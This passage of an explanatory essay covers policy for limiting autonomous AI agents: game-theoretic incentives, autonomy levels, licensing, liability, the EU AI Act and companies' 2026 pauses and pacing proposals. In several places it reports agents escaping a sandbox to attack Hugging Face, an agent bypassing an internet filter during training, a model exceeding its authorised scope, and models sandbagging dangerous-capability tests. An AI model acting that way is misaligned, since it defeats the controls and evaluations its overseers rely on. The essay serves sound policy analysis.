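The model leaves out a lot. Real companies choose degrees of agency, start from unequal positions and can't always see what their rivals are doing. The payoffs also cover only the two companies. And real companies make the choice repeatedly, which can help an agreement last. In the original game, a company that breaks an agreement gains 1 this year but loses 1 in every later year if its rival responds by permanently switching to building agents. Cheating then brings no net gain as long as the company values each year at least half as much as the one before.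 This deterrent works only if the rival notices quickly and the cheating company can't gain a lasting lead, which it might do if its agents speed up its own research.

Players' beliefs about the payoffs also affect whether they build agents. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that no participant in the race toward superintelligence can stop alone, and that none can safely win. A country that saw a rival about to win would have a strong motive to steal or sabotage the rival's system. He compares this with the late Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union realised that nuclear winter would make even an unanswered attack disastrous for the attacker, and agreed to reduce their arsenals. In the game, a similar realisation would lower the payoff a lone agent-builder expects, without any new law.

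### Rules about what the software controls

A law against agents has to define them. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) divides systems into five levels by how much of the program's behaviour the model controls.

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing beyond its own output | Summarises a complaint for a member of staff |
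| Router | Which path the program takes | Sends the complaint to refunds or repairs |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | Looks up the customer's order |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take and when to stop | Investigates until it finds the cause |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes its own program to search the company's records |

Mitchell and colleagues would rule out only the top level of autonomy, where a system writes and runs its own code. At the other four levels, developers decide what code the system can use, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. A system that writes and runs its own code can create security breaches that nobody foresaw, and Mitchell and colleagues found no clear benefit of full autonomy to offset this risk. They recall that in 1980 American computers falsely reported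 more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and that the error came to light only because people compared separate warning systems.

An inspector could work out a system's level largely by reading the software around the model. The rule would also cover scaffolds, since putting a permitted model in a loop raises the whole system's level.

The boundary of the highest level is harder to apply. Mitchell and colleagues define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints". Coding agents routinely write and run code, so a strict reading would ban the most successful agents on the market. If a sandbox counts as a constraint, the rule would permit nearly all of them, including the agents that broke out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. A developer could also give a model a single approved function that runs any command it receives, then claim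 to have built only a multi-step agent. The levels are also a poor guide to harm, since a tool-calling system that can transfer any sum from a bank account may do more damage than an agent that writes code to draw charts.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, use "fully autonomous" differently, to mean AI that can develop its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. Their rule against such AI would allow a coding agent that sticks to its assigned task, but not an unsupervised research system that chooses its own questions.

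This is closer to what worries people about agents, but an inspector can't read a system's objectives from its code. It is also unclear whether the agents in the July incident would count as having developed an objective, since they adopted the break-in as a means to an assigned goal. Testing the model alone would not be enough, because a scaffold could repeatedly prompt it to propose a new goal and then pursue it.

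Another option is to measure how much user involvement an agent requests. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a proposal by Feng and colleagues to do this, since capability tests don't reveal it. An agent that asks for approval 20 times in 100 actions would rate as less autonomous than one that asks twice. But a user could write a short script that answers "yes" every time, and while a regulator could check the product a company sells, it couldn't check what every customer does with it.

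### Restricting a combination of abilities

Aguirre would focus the rules on systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He thinks people can get most of what they want from AI that lacks at least one of the three. AlphaFold, for example, is highly intelligent and a self-driving car is autonomous, but both are narrow.

He proposes licences that get stricter as these properties combine. A developer could train a system strong in one of them without special permission. A system strong in two would need registration before training, and independent audits and evidence of safety before release. A system strong in all three would need official approval of its safety plan before training began. Its developer could release it only with guarantees that included an off-switch nobody could remove.

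Aguirre accounts for scaffolds. He counts a system as strongly autonomous if it can perform complex, multi-step tasks without much oversight, or if somebody can easily make it do so. A "passive" system has to remain passive even after modest modification. This closes the loophole, but it would put almost any leading language model, and perhaps Scientist AI, in the strictest category, even if the developer meant the system only to answer questions.

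Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very capable and general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. He suggests training models to plan poorly, or building oracles that avoid questions about what to do. Both would make the tools somewhat less useful to buyers.

Any rating would also go out of date. Aguirre gives GPT-4 as an example of a model without strong autonomy, but a better scaffold might change that. Regulators would therefore have to retest each model as scaffolds improved.

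As a backstop, Aguirre proposes an international limit on computing power, starting at 10<sup>27</sup> operations for training a model. Computing power is much easier to measure, but limiting it restricts a pure predictor as much as an agent. The limit would also need regular tightening. He cites evidence that the computation needed for a given performance at image recognition has fallen 2.5-fold each year. If the same held for the most capable models, developers could match today's largest permitted model with about a hundredth of the computing power after five years.

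### Making developers pay for harm

Liability changes developers' financial incentives more directly. Under ordinary fault-based liability, a developer pays for harm only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay however careful it was. Aguirre wants strict liability for systems that combine all three properties, and personal liability for executives in cases of gross negligence. Developers of narrow, weak or passive systems would face only the ordinary rules, which would give companies a reason to build them.

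Suppose each point in the two-company game is worth $1 billion, and building agents brings a 2 percent chance of an accident that costs other people $100 billion. The expected damage is $2 billion, so strict liability lowers the lone agent-builder's payoff from 4 to 2, which makes mutual restraint stable. But if courts find the developer at fault in only a quarter of such accidents, fault-based liability costs it an average of $0.5 billion. Its payoff is then 3.5, so building agents is again the better choice. Strict liability also fails if the company can pay no more than $30 billion, because its expected cost is then only $0.6 billion. Aguirre accepts that liability is the wrong way to prevent the largest harms and wants regulators to prevent them instead.

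A court can look at the whole system that caused an accident, including the scaffold, so adding a scaffold does not avoid liability, but it does raise the question of who pays. Aguirre would make all the parties responsible for the system liable and let them divide the damages among themselves. Fourie suggests that the law could consider treating an AI system as a legal agent but not a moral one, much as it treats a corporation. This might help when nobody can trace an action to a particular person. But an AI system has no money to pay damages, and its developer would have less reason to be careful if the system were held liable instead.

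### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mentions autonomy but sets no limit on it. Its definition of an AI system refers to "varying levels of autonomy", which covers both chatbots and agents. The Act classifies systems mainly by what people use them for. A program that ranks job applicants counts as high-risk even if it only advises a recruiter, whereas an agent that writes software by itself may not be high-risk. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee and stop them. The European Commission can also consider a general-purpose model's autonomy and access to tools when it decides whether the model poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the provider.

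The Act does not prohibit any system for its level of autonomy alone, and it does not require anyone to show that a tool could not do an agent's job. Adding a scaffold to a permitted model therefore does not evade the Act, but it may not bring stricter duties unless it changes the system's purpose. Aguirre adds that the Act exempts military AI, is hard to enforce against American companies, and does not treat AGI or superintelligence as an unacceptable risk.

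### Restraint in 2026

Companies have shown some restraint without laws requiring it. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted external cyber-security evaluations.

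In September, an OpenAI agent got around a filter on its internet access during training and queried an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded with a wider pause on its most capable models, including their use with tools. The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal safety tests.

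These decisions fit the version of the game in which accidents lower the agent-builder's payoff. Both companies had recently had incidents, and another incident would embarrass them and might bring legal trouble. But OpenAI planned to resume training once it had better safeguards, so it was making its agents safer rather than giving them up.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a more general slowdown that month in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's. He also proposed that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The evaluators matter most for trust because they could tell each company whether its rivals kept their promises. Anthropic committed to admitting them,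 and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down* reports that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Elon Musk supported the idea of pacing but thought companies were more likely to withhold new abilities from the public than to slow their research.

The promise has been hard to keep in full. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received full employee-like access, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown. A leader has more to gain than its rivals from an agreement that preserves everyone's position. This is a reason to let someone else set the limits, but it doesn't show that limits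 are a bad idea.

At the end of September, President Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls and an external auditor. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, welcomed the accord, but InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his warning that one company backing out of its commitments would be enough to endanger the public.

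He therefore proposed legislation on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the authorities block a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, by making companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait. If a company finished a new model every six months, a 14-day wait would keep each model out of this research for about 8 percent of the six months, and a 90-day wait would keep it out for about half. Older models could continue the research during the wait.

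Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next leading model from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues, which will make up for some of the delay. The companies kept releasing models. *Страх от загуба на контрол*, an article on a Bulgarian news site, reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account, reports that Anthropic has since paused further general releases, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

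Governments have been less willing to slow down. Alberto Romero reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal and that China dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The United States and China have taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which could build some trust but would not limit what either develops. Fourie cites the view that a global moratorium on the most advanced research is unlikely. He also notes that models sometimes deliberately underperform on tests for dangerous abilities, which is a problem for pauses triggered by those tests.

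### Slower agents are still agents

None of these measures commits a company to building a tool where an agent would be more profitable. Postponing pretraining delays both tools and agents. The waiting period restricts only the use of new models for AI research, though that use is important because it is where companies have the strongest reason to remove people. OpenAI's September pause came closest to restricting agency because it applied to tool use, but it was temporary.

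Some newer proposals would limit intelligence instead. UA.News reports that on the day Amodei published his second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes a bill by Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI. Amodei thinks a complete stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first.

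A government could favour non-agents by applying lighter rules to systems that stay passive, as Aguirre suggests, or by paying for a full-scale test of a design such as Scientist AI. Developers would then benefit from choosing a non-agent, rather than only risking losses by building an agent too quickly.

### Would waiting make agents arrive more abruptly?

If rules hold agents back while models keep improving, agents could arrive more suddenly. The agents of 2023 did little harm partly because the models inside them were weak. Suppose a law had banned scaffolds that year but let chatbots keep improving, and the law then collapsed in 2030. The first working agents would have had seven years of progress in planning and forecasting to draw on at once, and nobody would have learned from earlier, milder failures. Some people conclude that developers should build agents early, while the tools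 those agents could use are still limited.

The usual reply is that delay gives researchers time for safety work. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if used well. But he also thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models could not yet act coherently as agents, and studying their dangers then would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. His argument therefore gives much more support to slowing down once there are agents to study than to preventing agents from existing.

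How suddenly agents would arrive depends on what a rule restricts. A ban on scaffolds alone would let unused ability build up in the models, whereas postponing pretraining would not, because it delays the model that both tools and agents would run on. Withholding finished models from the public, as Musk expects companies to do, could mean a sudden jump for outsiders when the models were released. A licensing system could reduce the jump by letting agents take on more serious work in stages. Better tools could also help people defend themselves, for example by checking what agents propose to do.

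Delay also helps little unless developers use the time to work on safety and security. According to UA.News, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 others. A company that paused one training run but kept the same people working on capabilities would gain much less from the delay.
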